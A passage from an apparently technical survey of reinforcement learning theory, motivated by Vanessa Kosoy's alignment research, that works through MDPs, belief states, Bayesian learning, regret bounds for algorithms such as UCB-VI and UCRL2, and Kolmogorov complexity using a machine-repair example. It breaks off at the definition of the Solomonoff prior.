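# Foundations of a formal theory of learning agents beyond classical reinforcement learning

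## The classical model of a learner and its environment

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error. An agent takes an action, its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent starts without knowing the environment and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. A chess program, a warehouse robot, and a doctor choosing treatments for a long run of similar patients all fit this description. Theorists have proved how fast a learner can approach the best possible behaviour, but their proofs need strong assumptions. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, lists the usual ones: the agent can see everything relevant about its situation, the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can recover from any mistake.

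Few interesting agents operate under those conditions. Some reinforcement learning theorists are among those asking what a theory would have to add to cover agents in general, ones that build models of a large and unforgiving world and plan toward goals in it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) takes up a complaint from recent work in reinforcement learning that the field formalises the environment heavily but has no formal theory of the agent.

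Vanessa Kosoy works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend, and wants a mathematical theory of agents. In an interview with Will Petillo, she informally described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses those models to make long-term plans. She means this to include humans, partly because she would like to use the theory to formalise how a machine could learn a person's values. Her programme starts from classical reinforcement learning theory and AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its world, and looks for what they lack. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group, Kosoy says the practical hope is to prove that particular alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions.

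### The interaction loop

At each discrete time step, the agent chooses an action from a finite set and the environment returns an observation, which here includes the reward. The history is the sequence of all actions and observations so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation for every history and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a distribution over actions, for every history. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and outgoing data packets, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the history is everything the robot has received or emitted.

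The definitions of agent and environment are symmetric. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. The reward breaks this symmetry, and so does the way theorists ask what the agent should do but take the environment as given.

These definitions exclude almost nothing, which makes learning hard. Each history is longer than the one before, so no history occurs twice within a single run, and a learner has no repeated cases from which to estimate what comes next. To make such estimates, it needs some reason to treat different moments as the same.

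### Markov decision processes and their values

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is an environment with the Markov property, which means that the current observed state and the action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. Specifying an MDP requires only the states, the actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward r(s, a).

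Suppose a machine has two states, working and broken. At each step, a working machine gives its owner a reward of 1 and breaks with probability 0.1. When the machine is broken, the owner can either repair it, which gives a reward of 0 for that step and makes it work at the next, or run it, which gives 0.5 and leaves it broken. If the owner's policy depends only on the current state and does not randomise, the owner must either always repair a broken machine or never repair it.

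Comparing them requires a measure of total reward, but the plain sum over an endless run is infinite for both. The discounted return avoids this by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward seven steps away counts for a little less than half as much as one received now, and a machine that never broke would have a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The finite-horizon return sums the rewards over a fixed number of steps, so it needs no discount.

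A value function is the expected return under a given policy π. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π throughout. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π from then on. The best achievable state values, written V∗, satisfy the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V∗(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) }

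where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The worth of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads. For a fixed policy the same equation holds without the maximum, with the policy's own action in place of a.

Suppose the owner always repairs. Write W for the value of a working machine and B for the value of a broken one:

W = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 W + 0.1 B)

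B = 0 + 0.9 W

Putting the second line into the first gives W = 1 + 0.81 W + 0.081 W, so W = 1/0.109, which is about 9.17, and B is about 8.26. Breakdowns therefore take about 0.83 from the owner's possible 10. An owner who never repairs gets 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 when starting with a broken machine and 7.63 when starting with a working one.

This shows that repairing beats never repairing. To show that it beats every other policy, including those that sometimes delay the repair, we compare the two actions at a broken machine when the owner will repair at every later opportunity. Repairing now is worth 8.26, while running the machine for one more step is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 8.26 = 7.93. So 9.17 and 8.26 satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, and since that equation has only one solution, they are the optimal values and repair is the optimal action. The same algebra for general γ shows that repair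 is optimal if the owner is patient enough, with γ above about 0.53.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a short argument for uniqueness, stated for action values. If two guesses at the values differ by at most d at every state, putting each through the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives results that differ by at most 0.9d. Averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, multiplying by 0.9 shrinks it, and taking the best action cannot widen it. Two distinct solutions are impossible because this step would leave both unchanged and yet bring them closer together. The owner also gains nothing by randomising, because the value of a random choice is an average of the values of the actions, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in more general terms in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, and an average never exceeds the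 largest number in it.

With a finite horizon, the best action can depend on the time remaining. Working backwards from the end without discounting shows this for a broken machine. With one step left, running it yields 0.5 and repairing it yields 0, so the owner should run it, since no time remains to benefit from a repair. With two steps left, both options yield 1. With three left, repairing yields 1.95 and running yields 1.5, so the owner should repair it. A finite-horizon policy therefore has to specify an action for each state at each step.

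### Planning and learning

So far the owner has known every number in the problem. Finding the best policy from a full description of the environment is called planning, and the only obstacle is computation. A problem with two states can be solved by hand, and there are two classical algorithms for larger MDPs. Value iteration starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If the values start at zero in the machine example, the first two sweeps favour running a broken machine and the third favours repairing it. This matches the finite-horizon case because the values after k sweeps are the best discounted returns over k steps. Each sweep multiplies the error by at most 0.9, so 65 sweeps bring every value within 0.01 of the truth. Policy iteration computes the values of a whole policy and then switches to the actions that look best under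 those values. Starting from "never repair", it computes that a broken machine is worth 5 if run and 0.9 × 7.63 = 6.87 if repaired now, so it switches to repair. No further change improves the policy.

Learning is the harder problem, because the owner no longer knows how often the machine breaks or what a repair does. The owner can find out only by acting, and those actions determine what data the owner collects. An owner who never attempts a repair, for example, gets no evidence about repairs. This creates a conflict between exploration, which gathers information, and exploitation, which uses the information already gathered.

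When the MDP is known, a policy can depend on the current state alone, but a learner's policy must also depend on its history, even if the environment is an MDP. For example, someone who has watched ten repairs fail should act differently from someone who has watched none, even though both face the same broken machine.

Model-based methods estimate the transition probabilities and rewards, then plan as if the estimates were correct. For example, after 12 breakdowns in 100 steps, the owner estimates the breakdown probability as 0.12, puts it into the Bellman equation and solves the equation. An estimate good enough to predict the results of actions is a world model.

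Model-free methods learn values or policies directly, without estimating a model of the environment. Q-learning, the best-known of them, stores one number for each pair of state and action but does not record which states the actions lead to. After each step, it moves the number for the pair just tried part of the way toward the reward received plus γ times the highest number stored for the state just reached.

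Model-free methods can save a lot of memory. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a table of action values has 10,000 entries, while a full table of transition probabilities has 10 million. Chen and colleagues define a method as model-free if it needs substantially less memory than a full description of the model. Model-based methods do better on the amount of data needed. Chen and colleagues report that, in finite MDPs, these methods reach the statistical optimum in each of the three main settings for collecting data, while standard versions of Q-learning miss it in some regimes. It is an open question whether any model-free method can match them in all regimes and keep its memory advantage.

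### When the state is hidden

In an MDP, the agent observes the state. In a partially observed MDP (POMDP), the states and transitions are as before, but the agent receives only an observation whose probability depends on the hidden state. Suppose the owner sees neither the machine nor its earnings, only a gauge that reads "working" or "broken" after each step and is right with probability 0.85. Suppose also that repairing a working machine wastes the step.

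The latest reading is now a poor guide, because earlier ones carry information too. The belief state collects all of it: it is the probability of each hidden state given the whole history. The owner updates it in two moves, first allowing for what the machine may have done and then reweighing by the reading. Start with a machine that certainly works and run it for a step. Before looking at the gauge, the probability that it still works is 0.9. If the gauge reads "broken", the probability becomes

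0.9 × 0.15 / (0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85) ≈ 0.61.

If a second run also gives "broken", the same calculation gives about 0.18. The beliefs in the two cases are very different, even though the last reading is the same.

*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) describes the belief as a lossless summary of the history, meaning that an agent that acts on its belief can do as well as one that remembers everything. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, a result that Garrido-Merchán traces to Karl Johan Åström's work of 1965.

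With three steps left and a discount of 0.9, repairing now is worth 1.67 to the owner whatever the belief. Running is worth about 1.36 + 1.23b, where b is the probability that the machine works. Running is therefore better when b is above about 0.26, so the best plan is to keep running after one bad reading and repair after two. The optimal value here is the maximum of two linear functions of b, and for any finite horizon it is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the belief. The drawback of the reduction is that it replaces two hidden states with a continuum of beliefs, and the number of linear functions can grow quickly with the horizon.

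A POMDP must have finitely many hidden states. Without this restriction, as Leike points out, any environment would be a POMDP, because each possible history could count as a state.

### Hypotheses and priors

The same device turns learning into a kind of planning. Suppose someone inherits a broken machine and knows everything about it except whether repairs work. In one possible environment, they always work, as before. In the other, they never work, so an attempt gives a reward of 0 and changes nothing. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of environments it treats as possible, which in this example has two members. A larger class might contain an environment for every breakage probability between 0 and 1, or every MDP with two states.

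A prior is a probability distribution over the hypothesis class before any data arrive. Let q be the prior probability that repairs work. Bayes' rule updates the prior to a posterior as the history grows, and for this pair of hypotheses a single attempt at repair shows which is true. The unknown environment behaves like a hidden state. Combining the machine's condition and the current posterior into one state gives an MDP whose transition probabilities are all known. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes this construction, the Bayes-adaptive MDP, for the case where the environment's transition probabilities are unknown.

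A policy that is optimal in the combined problem is Bayes-optimal: it maximises expected reward averaged over the prior. For the heir the calculation is short. Running the machine forever is worth 5 under either hypothesis. Attempting one repair is worth 8.26 if repairs work. If they do not, it is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because the heir loses a step and then runs the machine as it is. The attempt is worthwhile when

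8.26q + 4.5(1 − q) > 5,

which holds for q above about 0.13. Nobody had to add a separate rule telling the heir to explore, since the value of the information is already in the sum. At q = 0.5 the Bayes-optimal policy is worth 6.38 on average. An heir who learned the truth in advance would average 6.63, and the difference of 0.25 is the price of ignorance. Larger problems are much less obliging. Finding a Bayes-optimal policy is generally intractable, according to *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011).

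All of this assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true. A learning problem is realizable when the true environment belongs to the hypothesis class, or, in the wording of *Embedded Agency* (2019), when it has at least some probability in the prior. Suppose instead that each repair attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. The best policy is then to keep trying until one succeeds, and a broken machine is worth about 7.40 under that policy. But the heir's first attempt fails with probability 0.4, and Bayes' rule then makes the heir certain that the machine is "past mending", which is false. From then on the heir runs the machine broken, for a value of 5.

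Realizability does not guarantee good behaviour either. Suppose that repairs do work, but the heir starts with q = 0.05. Attempting a repair then has a lower expected reward than running the broken machine, so the Bayes-optimal heir never tries, and collects 5 when it could have collected 8.26. It never learns that repairs work, because running a broken machine yields 0.5 under both hypotheses. Leike proves that in a realizable problem with countably many hypotheses, all with positive prior probability, a Bayesian learner's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth. The heir's estimate of that value is correct from the first day, but it underestimates the value of attempting a repair, which the theorem does not cover because the heir never attempts one.

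A Bayes-optimal learner maximizes expected reward averaged over the prior, so it can still do badly in the environment it actually faces. Guarantees for each environment in the class are usually stated in terms of regret, which is the reward that the best policy for the true environment would have earned minus the reward that the learner earned.

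## Regret bounds and the assumptions they rest on

In the setting that theorists understand best, the agent's life consists of K episodes of H steps each, and the environment returns to a starting state between episodes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no episode pays more than H. Before episode k the learner settles on a policy πₖ, using everything it has observed so far. Its regret is

Regret(K) = Σ over k of { V∗(sₖ) − V^πₖ(sₖ) }

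where sₖ is the starting state of episode k and the values are expected rewards over H steps.

A learner that never improves loses about the same amount in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to K. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode tends to zero, and in this sense an agent with sublinear regret learns. For example, a learner with regret 100√K has lost an average of 10 per episode after 100 episodes and 0.1 after a million.

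Low regret also yields a single good policy. If we draw one of the K policies at random, its expected shortfall is the regret divided by K, and the actual shortfall is unlikely to be many times larger. Chen and colleagues use this argument to turn regret bounds into bounds on sample complexity, the amount of data a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best.

Bayesian regret is regret averaged over the prior. For the heir to the broken machine, at even odds that repairs work, it is 0.25, the expected reward lost by not knowing whether they do. A fully informed agent's reward does not depend on the learner's actions, so minimising Bayesian regret is the same as maximising expected reward. If the heir's probability that repairs work is q = 0.05, the heir never attempts one and has a Bayesian regret of 0.05 × 3.26 = 0.16, but loses 3.26 if repairs work. Most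 of the theorems below therefore bound the regret in every environment of the class.

### Optimism

Suppose a firm calls one of two repairers each day and gives the job a noisy score. The first repairer has averaged 0.60 over 400 jobs and the second 0.50 over 25. If the firm always chose the repairer with the higher average, it might never call the second again, although 25 noisy scores are weak evidence of how good that repairer is.

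The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which goes back to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985, adds a bonus to each option's average and picks the highest total. In Chen and colleagues' version the bonus is √(2 log(T²/δ)/N), where N is the number of jobs the repairer has done so far, T is the total number of days and δ is a small failure probability. With T = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1, the bonus is 0.28 for the first repairer and 1.14 for the second, which brings their totals to 0.88 and 1.64. If the second repairer's average stays at 0.50, the firm keeps calling that repairer until they have done about 219 jobs, and then goes back to the first.

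The bonus is large enough that average plus bonus very probably exceeds the true mean. An option whose mean is Δ below the best can therefore be chosen only about 1/Δ² times, up to a logarithmic factor. Each of those trials adds Δ to the regret, so the option adds about 1/Δ in total. Options with a tiny Δ take many trials to rule out but add little regret per trial, and in the worst case the total regret over A options and T trials is about √(AT).

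### UCB-VI

Azar and colleagues carried this principle over to MDPs in 2017 with UCB-VI, short for upper confidence bound value iteration. The learner knows the S states, the A actions and the rewards. It does not know the transition probabilities, which may differ from one step of the episode to the next. Before each episode it works through four stages:

1. **Empirical model.** For every state, action and step, it divides the number of times that s′ followed by the number of tries: P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) = Nₕ(s, a, s′)/Nₕ(s, a).
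2. **Exploration bonus.** It computes bₕ(s, a), which is roughly √(v/N) + H/N. Here N is the number of tries and v is the variance, under the empirical model, of the value of the next state.
3. **Optimistic value.** Starting from the last step and moving back, it sets Qₕ(s, a) = min{ rₕ(s, a) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) + bₕ(s, a), H } and Vₕ(s) = max over a of Qₕ(s, a).
4. **Greedy action.** In each state it takes the action with the highest Q.

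It then plays the episode and adds the new transitions to its counts. Every untried action starts with a Q-value of H, the maximum total reward per episode, so choosing actions greedily produces exploration without a separate exploration rule.

The bonus covers the likely error of the empirical model, so with high probability the optimistic value of the starting state is at least V∗. The regret in an episode is then at most the optimistic value minus the true value of πₖ. Both are values of the same policy, the first in the learner's model with the bonus added and the second in the real environment. The policy is nearly optimal if the gap between them is small, but if the gap is large, the policy leads the learner to places where the model is badly wrong, and the data it collects there shrink the bonuses.

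The regret bound comes from adding up the bonuses along the paths the learner takes, ignoring smaller terms. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √(v/N) is at most the square root of the sum of 1/N times the square root of the sum of the variances. Each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … to the first sum. This series grows only logarithmically, so the first sum is about SAH. The second is about KH², because the total reward in one episode lies between 0 and H, so the variances of its steps add up to at most H². The bound is therefore √(SAH · KH²) = √(SAH³K). A bonus based only on the range H, not the variance, would give √(SAH⁴K), which is about 4.5 times as large when H = 20.

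The full theorem, as Chen and colleagues state it, bounds the regret of UCB-VI by

√(SAH³K) + S²AH³

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Take 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps per episode and 100,000 episodes. The leading term is √(50 × 8,000 × 100,000) = 200,000, an average loss of 2 per episode. Any learner at all has regret of at most HK = 2,000,000, so this would be a real guarantee. But the second term is 100 × 5 × 8,000 = 4,000,000, twice the trivial bound, and it makes the theorem empty. The sum drops below the trivial bound only after about 215,000 episodes, and the leading term takes over only after S³AH³ = 40 million. Theorists call this waiting period the burn-in.

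The second term comes from how the proof handles dependent data. The learner computes its empirical model and its optimistic values from the same past episodes, so the standard inequalities for independent samples do not apply to the two together. The proof for UCB-VI replaces the optimistic values with the true optimal ones, which are fixed numbers, but this introduces a large error while the estimates are still poor. Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP) differs only slightly from UCB-VI. It updates its model and policy only when the number of visits to some combination of state, action and step reaches a power of two. This leaves so few possible update schedules that a proof can treat each one separately and add up the failure probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proved that the regret of MVP is at most the smaller of √(SAH³K) and HK, again up to logarithms, for every K. Nobody knows whether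 UCB-VI actually has the long burn-in or whether it is only an artifact of the proof.

No algorithm can improve on MVP's bound in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues' proof uses an environment with two states. One gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives no reward and lasts until the episode ends. Every action in the rewarding state has about a 1/H chance of leaving it, but for one unknown action the chance is lower by about ε/H². Choosing wrongly throughout an episode adds about ε to the regret. Detecting such a small difference takes about H³/ε² trials per action, or AH³/ε² episodes in total. If ε is just too small to detect in K episodes, it is about √(AH³/K), and the regret over those episodes is about Kε = √(AH³K). Using many independent copies of the two states, with the episodes divided among them, adds a factor of √S.

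These figures leave out large constants and logarithms. In the proof for MVP, the factor omitted from under the square root is above 50 billion in the example above, so the theorem as proved guarantees nothing at 100,000 episodes either. The formulas are useful for seeing how regret scales with the size of a problem, but much less useful for predicting the regret in any one problem.

### Learning without resets

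For an agent that runs continuously, the usual benchmark is ρ∗, the best long-run average reward per step. Regret after T steps is Tρ∗ minus the reward the agent has collected. In the machine example, an owner who always repairs averages ten working steps per repair step, so ρ∗ is 10/11, or about 0.91.

Such a learner has to recover on its own from whatever state its experiments lead to. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Its diameter D is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. The machine has a diameter of 10, because a working machine takes ten steps on average to break and a broken one takes one step to repair. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the diameter and argued that interesting regret bounds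 seem to need a finite one, since an experiment can put the learner in a bad region that takes up to D steps on average to return from.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows how regret can worsen when a learner cannot be sure that the diameter is finite. In its example, one action makes an average reward of 1 reachable with probability ε, while the best alternative gives 1/2. A learner that does not know ε can never rule out a very small positive value, so it has to keep trying the action even if ε is 0 and the action is useless. As a result, no algorithm that does well for every value of ε can keep its regret logarithmic when ε is 0.

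Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic about whole environments. It forms the set of all MDPs that fit the data within a margin of error, finds the one that allows the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for it. It repeats the calculation whenever the number of visits to some pair of state and action has doubled. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

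34 · D · S · √(AT log(T/δ)).

The constant is explicit, so we can compute the bound for the machine, which has two states, two actions and D = 10. With δ = 0.1, the bound falls below the trivial bound of 0.91T after about 21 million steps. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for large enough S, A, D and T, every algorithm has expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) in some MDP.

Later work closed most of the gap between the two by replacing the diameter with the bias span, the largest difference in total reward between starting states. The span never exceeds the diameter and can be far smaller. For the two-state machine it is 0.91, because starting broken loses one step of average reward. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) gave the first efficient algorithm that reaches the optimal rate √(span · SAT) without needing the span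 as an input. However, it reaches that rate only after a burn-in of span¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps, or more than 10¹⁷ for the two-state machine.

*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) gives the best result so far. Its algorithm has the same optimal rate and cuts the burn-in to span²S³A, about 13 steps for the machine if we again ignore constants and logarithms. Like UCB-VI, it adds bonuses to estimated values, and it treats the average-reward problem as a discounted one with γ = 1 − 1/T. If the algorithm is given the span, its regret also shrinks as the environment becomes less random, and is nearly constant in a deterministic one. Any algorithm that isn't given the span must have an extra regret term of at least span² · SA, while an algorithm that is given it can make this term linear in the span.

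Zamir and colleagues also bound γ-regret, which compares the learner at each step with the best discounted value available from its current state. Sublinear γ-regret is possible even in environments that are not communicating. However, this benchmark is lenient, because once the learner has fallen into a trap, the benchmark includes only the reward still obtainable from inside the trap.

### Large state spaces

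All of these bounds grow with S, so they are useless when the number of states is astronomical. A learner with a smaller hypothesis class may still succeed, and one would like a single number that measures how hard a given class is. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) proposes the decision-estimation coefficient. Let M̄ be the learner's current estimate of the environment, called the nominal model, and let λ > 0 be a price on information. The coefficient is

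min over p, max over M of E{ regret of π in M − λ · d²(M(π), M̄(π)) }

where the learner draws the policy π from a distribution p, M ranges over the hypothesis class, and d² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how differently M and M̄ predict what the learner will see under π.

This is the value of a game in which the learner picks p and an opponent picks the environment where p does worst, with a penalty of λ for every unit by which that environment's observations would differ from what the learner's current estimate predicts. If the value is small, the learner can choose its policies so that wherever it does badly, it also sees something that its estimate did not predict. The optimistic algorithms get the same effect through bonuses, and the coefficient measures whether any way of choosing policies could.

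Small coefficients lead to low regret. The Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm has regret of at most about λ log|M| plus T times the coefficient, where T is now the number of policies tried and |M| is the number of environments in the class. For a choice among A repairers, the coefficient is about A/λ, and the best λ gives regret of about √(AT log|M|). A corresponding lower bound holds for every algorithm, but it uses the coefficient of only a part of the class close to the nominal model.

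The upper and lower bounds do not quite match. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) points out that the estimation term, log|M|, appears only in the upper bound, and does not close the gap. This gap can be large. Suppose that each environment in the class also specifies a 1,000-bit pattern on a display unrelated to reward. The pattern adds about 693 to log|M|, even though a learner could ignore the display.

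The coefficient also assumes that the learner has a class of complete environments. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* contrasts this with two weaker starting points, a class of value functions or a class of policies that contains the optimal one. Many environments can share the same optimal values, so the class of value functions may be exponentially smaller than the class of environments, and in that case log|M| overstates what there is to learn. Most existing guarantees for value functions assume Bellman completeness, which means that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class. This assumption is odd because adding a function to the class can break it. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* lists as an open problem whether a learner can do without it, even when a single distribution of data would cover the states that all the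 candidate policies visit.

### The password game

The size of a problem can also be measured by the length of its description. Kosoy gave a counterexample to a regret bound of the form CᵃDᵇTᶜ with c < 1, where C is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Such a bound might seem plausible because an environment with a billion states may follow from a few simple rules, and a good learner might be expected to need only enough data to identify those rules.

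The agent uses a terminal locked with a password of m binary digits. Its actions are 0 and 1, and the state is the string of digits typed so far. A wrong password clears the string, and the right one unlocks the terminal. Once the terminal is unlocked, typing 0 keeps it unlocked and gives a reward of 1 per step, and typing 1 locks it again. No other state gives any reward.

The environment is communicating, and its diameter is less than 2m, since someone who knew the password could finish the current attempt and then type whatever was needed. Its description is also short, consisting of the terminal's rules, which are the same for every password, and m bits for the password. But a failed attempt rules out only one password. With m = 20 there are 1,048,576 passwords, so a learner that tries them in turn needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or roughly 10 million steps. One more digit adds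 one bit to the description and 2 to the diameter, but doubles the number of attempts. For most of the first 2ᵐ steps the learner earns nothing while the best policy earns nearly 1 per step, so regret is nearly T. The proposed bound would limit regret to a power of m times Tᶜ, which is far below T once m is large.

This does not contradict UCRL2's guarantee, because the password game has 2ᵐ states and the regret bound grows with the number of states. The decision-estimation coefficient also reflects the difficulty. We can treat each attempt as one choice with a reward of 1 for success, and take the nominal model to be that no password works. Whatever distribution over guesses the learner picks, some password has a probability of at most 1/2ᵐ. If that password is correct, the learner almost always fails and almost never sees anything that contradicts the nominal model. The coefficient is therefore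 at least 1 − (1 + 2λ)/2ᵐ, which stays close to 1 until λ is comparable to 2ᵐ.

Kosoy thinks the password is the wrong kind of information to expect a learner to infer. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that the learner can hope to remove by learning, and aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance. Bayesian regret depends on which uncertainty we treat as epistemic and which as aleatoric. For the heir with even odds that repairs work, the Bayesian regret is 0.25 if the two possibilities are separate hypotheses. We could instead describe a single environment in which an initial coin toss decides whether repairs will ever work. The heir's best policy and its expected reward of 6.38 stay the same, but the regret is zero because no policy does better in that environment.

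Kosoy proposes to separate structure from randomness with a tool from algorithmic statistics. Any object can be described as a program together with an input. Among the descriptions whose total length is close to the minimum, the length of the shortest program is the object's sophistication. Sophistication measures structure, and the rest of the description is random detail. In the password game, the program contains the rules of the terminal and the input is the password. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound that is polynomial in the length of the structured part and exponential in the length of the random part, and the password game would satisfy such a bound.

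Such a bound would be much too pessimistic about some easy problems. If the single password is replaced with m separate switches, each of which shows at once whether it is in the right position, the description still contains m random bits. The learner can get them all right in at most 2m tries, but the bound allows for a number exponential in m. The password is hard because the learner gets no feedback until all the bits are right, and sophistication does not measure this. A more general version of Kosoy's proposal averages the regret over a simple distribution on a family of environments, and includes a factor for the family's dimension. The random bits then belong to the draw from the distribution, and the dimension has to distinguish switches from passwords. The decision-estimation coefficient was designed to make this kind of distinction. Kosoy proposes both versions as bounds to aim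 for, not as theorems.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems for UCB-VI, MVP and UCRL2 assume that the learner knows the list of possible states and observes which one it is in. This is a strong assumption, and it also limits the size of the problems to which the theorems usefully apply. A room with 30 on-off switches has more than a billion states. With 5 actions and 20 steps per episode, even MVP's bound, ignoring constants, improves on the trivial bound only after SAH episodes, or more than 100 billion.

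The agent must also be able to recover from mistakes. In the episodic setting, resets ensure this. In the lower-bound example, the agent cannot leave the zero-reward state until the next episode begins. Regret bounds for learners without resets assume that the environment is communicating, or that it meets a slightly weaker condition that also allows states the agent eventually leaves for good.

Realizability can fail even when the hypothesis class contains every MDP with the given states and actions. It fails, for example, when the owner sees only an unreliable gauge and treats its reading as the state of the machine. Earlier readings also help predict what happens next, so no MDP with two states describes what the owner sees, and none of the bounds applies. The decision-estimation coefficient handles much richer classes, but its upper bound also requires the true environment to belong to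 the class.

The learner either knows the reward function or observes the reward at every step, and regret is calculated from those same rewards. The definition therefore does not cover goals about things the learner never observes.

Finally, regret counts steps in the environment but not the computation between them. UCB-VI and UCRL2 need computation polynomial in the number of states, which is modest for ten states but infeasible for the room with 30 switches. The decision-estimation coefficient is defined through a game over the entire hypothesis class, with no limit on the computation needed to solve it. An efficient algorithm can come years after a statistically optimal one. Zhang and Ji reached the optimal rate for learning without resets in 2019, but their algorithm must solve optimisation problems for which it has no efficient method. Boone and Zhang gave the first efficient algorithm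 with the same rate in 2024.

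## Learning in any computable environment

An owner who sees only an unreliable gauge has to work out which parts of the history matter. Remembering the whole history is not enough, because no history ever repeats. The agent needs to group histories so that all those in a group lead to the same futures with the same probabilities. If there are few enough groups, the agent can treat them as the states of an MDP.

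### Regular decision processes

In a regular decision process, a finite machine called a transducer can sort the histories. It reads the observations one at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states. Its state after any history determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward for each action.

*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly crosses a grid with two rows and m columns. Each column contains one enemy. Suppose the enemy is in the top row with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the bottom row. Whenever the agent hits an enemy, the probabilities of the two rows swap throughout the grid. The agent earns 1 for every enemy it avoids. It observes its position and whether it has just hit an enemy, but not whether the number of hits so far is even or odd, which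 determines the current probabilities. A transducer can track this parity with 2m states, one for each combination of column and parity. An agent that knows the parity avoids 90% of the enemies, while one that always takes the bottom row avoids 82%.

The learning algorithm first acts at random and restarts at random moments, then builds a transducer from the recorded episodes. It merges sets of histories whose recorded futures look alike, and adds a new state when the futures are clearly different. Merging pools data from many histories. Any particular history of 40 columns is very rare, but about half of all random histories have an even number of hits. The algorithm then solves the resulting MDP by value iteration. The learned policy runs the transducer on the history and takes the best action for the state it reaches.

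Ronca and De Giacomo prove that this finds a policy within ε of the best, with high probability, in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, the number of actions, the number n of transducer states, the largest reward, 1/(1 − γ), and three further quantities:

- **1/ρ.** The reachability ρ is the lowest probability with which random actions reach a given transducer state within n steps, leaving out states that they cannot reach.
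- **1/μ.** The distinguishability μ measures how easily the agent can tell states apart. If two histories have different futures, the probability of some particular continuation under random actions differs between them by more than μ.
- **1/η.** The degree of determinism η is the smallest non-zero probability of any observation.

They also prove that every algorithm needs all of these parameters, if a standard assumption from cryptography holds. The password game shows why reachability matters. A transducer with 2m states describes the game if the display shows only the last digit typed, because it needs to record only how many digits the agent has typed and whether all of them were right. But random typing has only about a 2/2ᵐ chance of unlocking the terminal within 2m steps.

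The bound is polynomial, but it includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³⁰, which is 10³⁰ for γ = 0.9. If the agent is given an upper limit on the number of states, the factor falls to 1/(1 − γ)⁶, or a million. The agent can also restart at any time, and its rewards during learning don't count.

The machine with the unreliable gauge is not a regular decision process. During a long run of "working" readings, the owner's belief approaches a limit without reaching it. Each belief gives a different probability for the next reading, so no finite number of states is enough. To cover this machine and many other environments, we can take the hypothesis class to be every environment that a computer program can simulate. The agent then needs a prior over programs.

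### Kolmogorov complexity and the Solomonoff prior

A universal machine U is a computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. The choice of U changes K by at most a constant. If a program of c bits lets another machine imitate U, complexity on that machine is at most c bits higher than on U. No program can compute K(x) for every x.

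Ray Solomonoff used programs to define a prior in the 1960s. Suppose a fair coin supplies the bits on U's input tape. The prior probability of x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, |p| is the length of p in bits, and each program counts only up to the last bit it needs. Each extra bit halves a program's weight.

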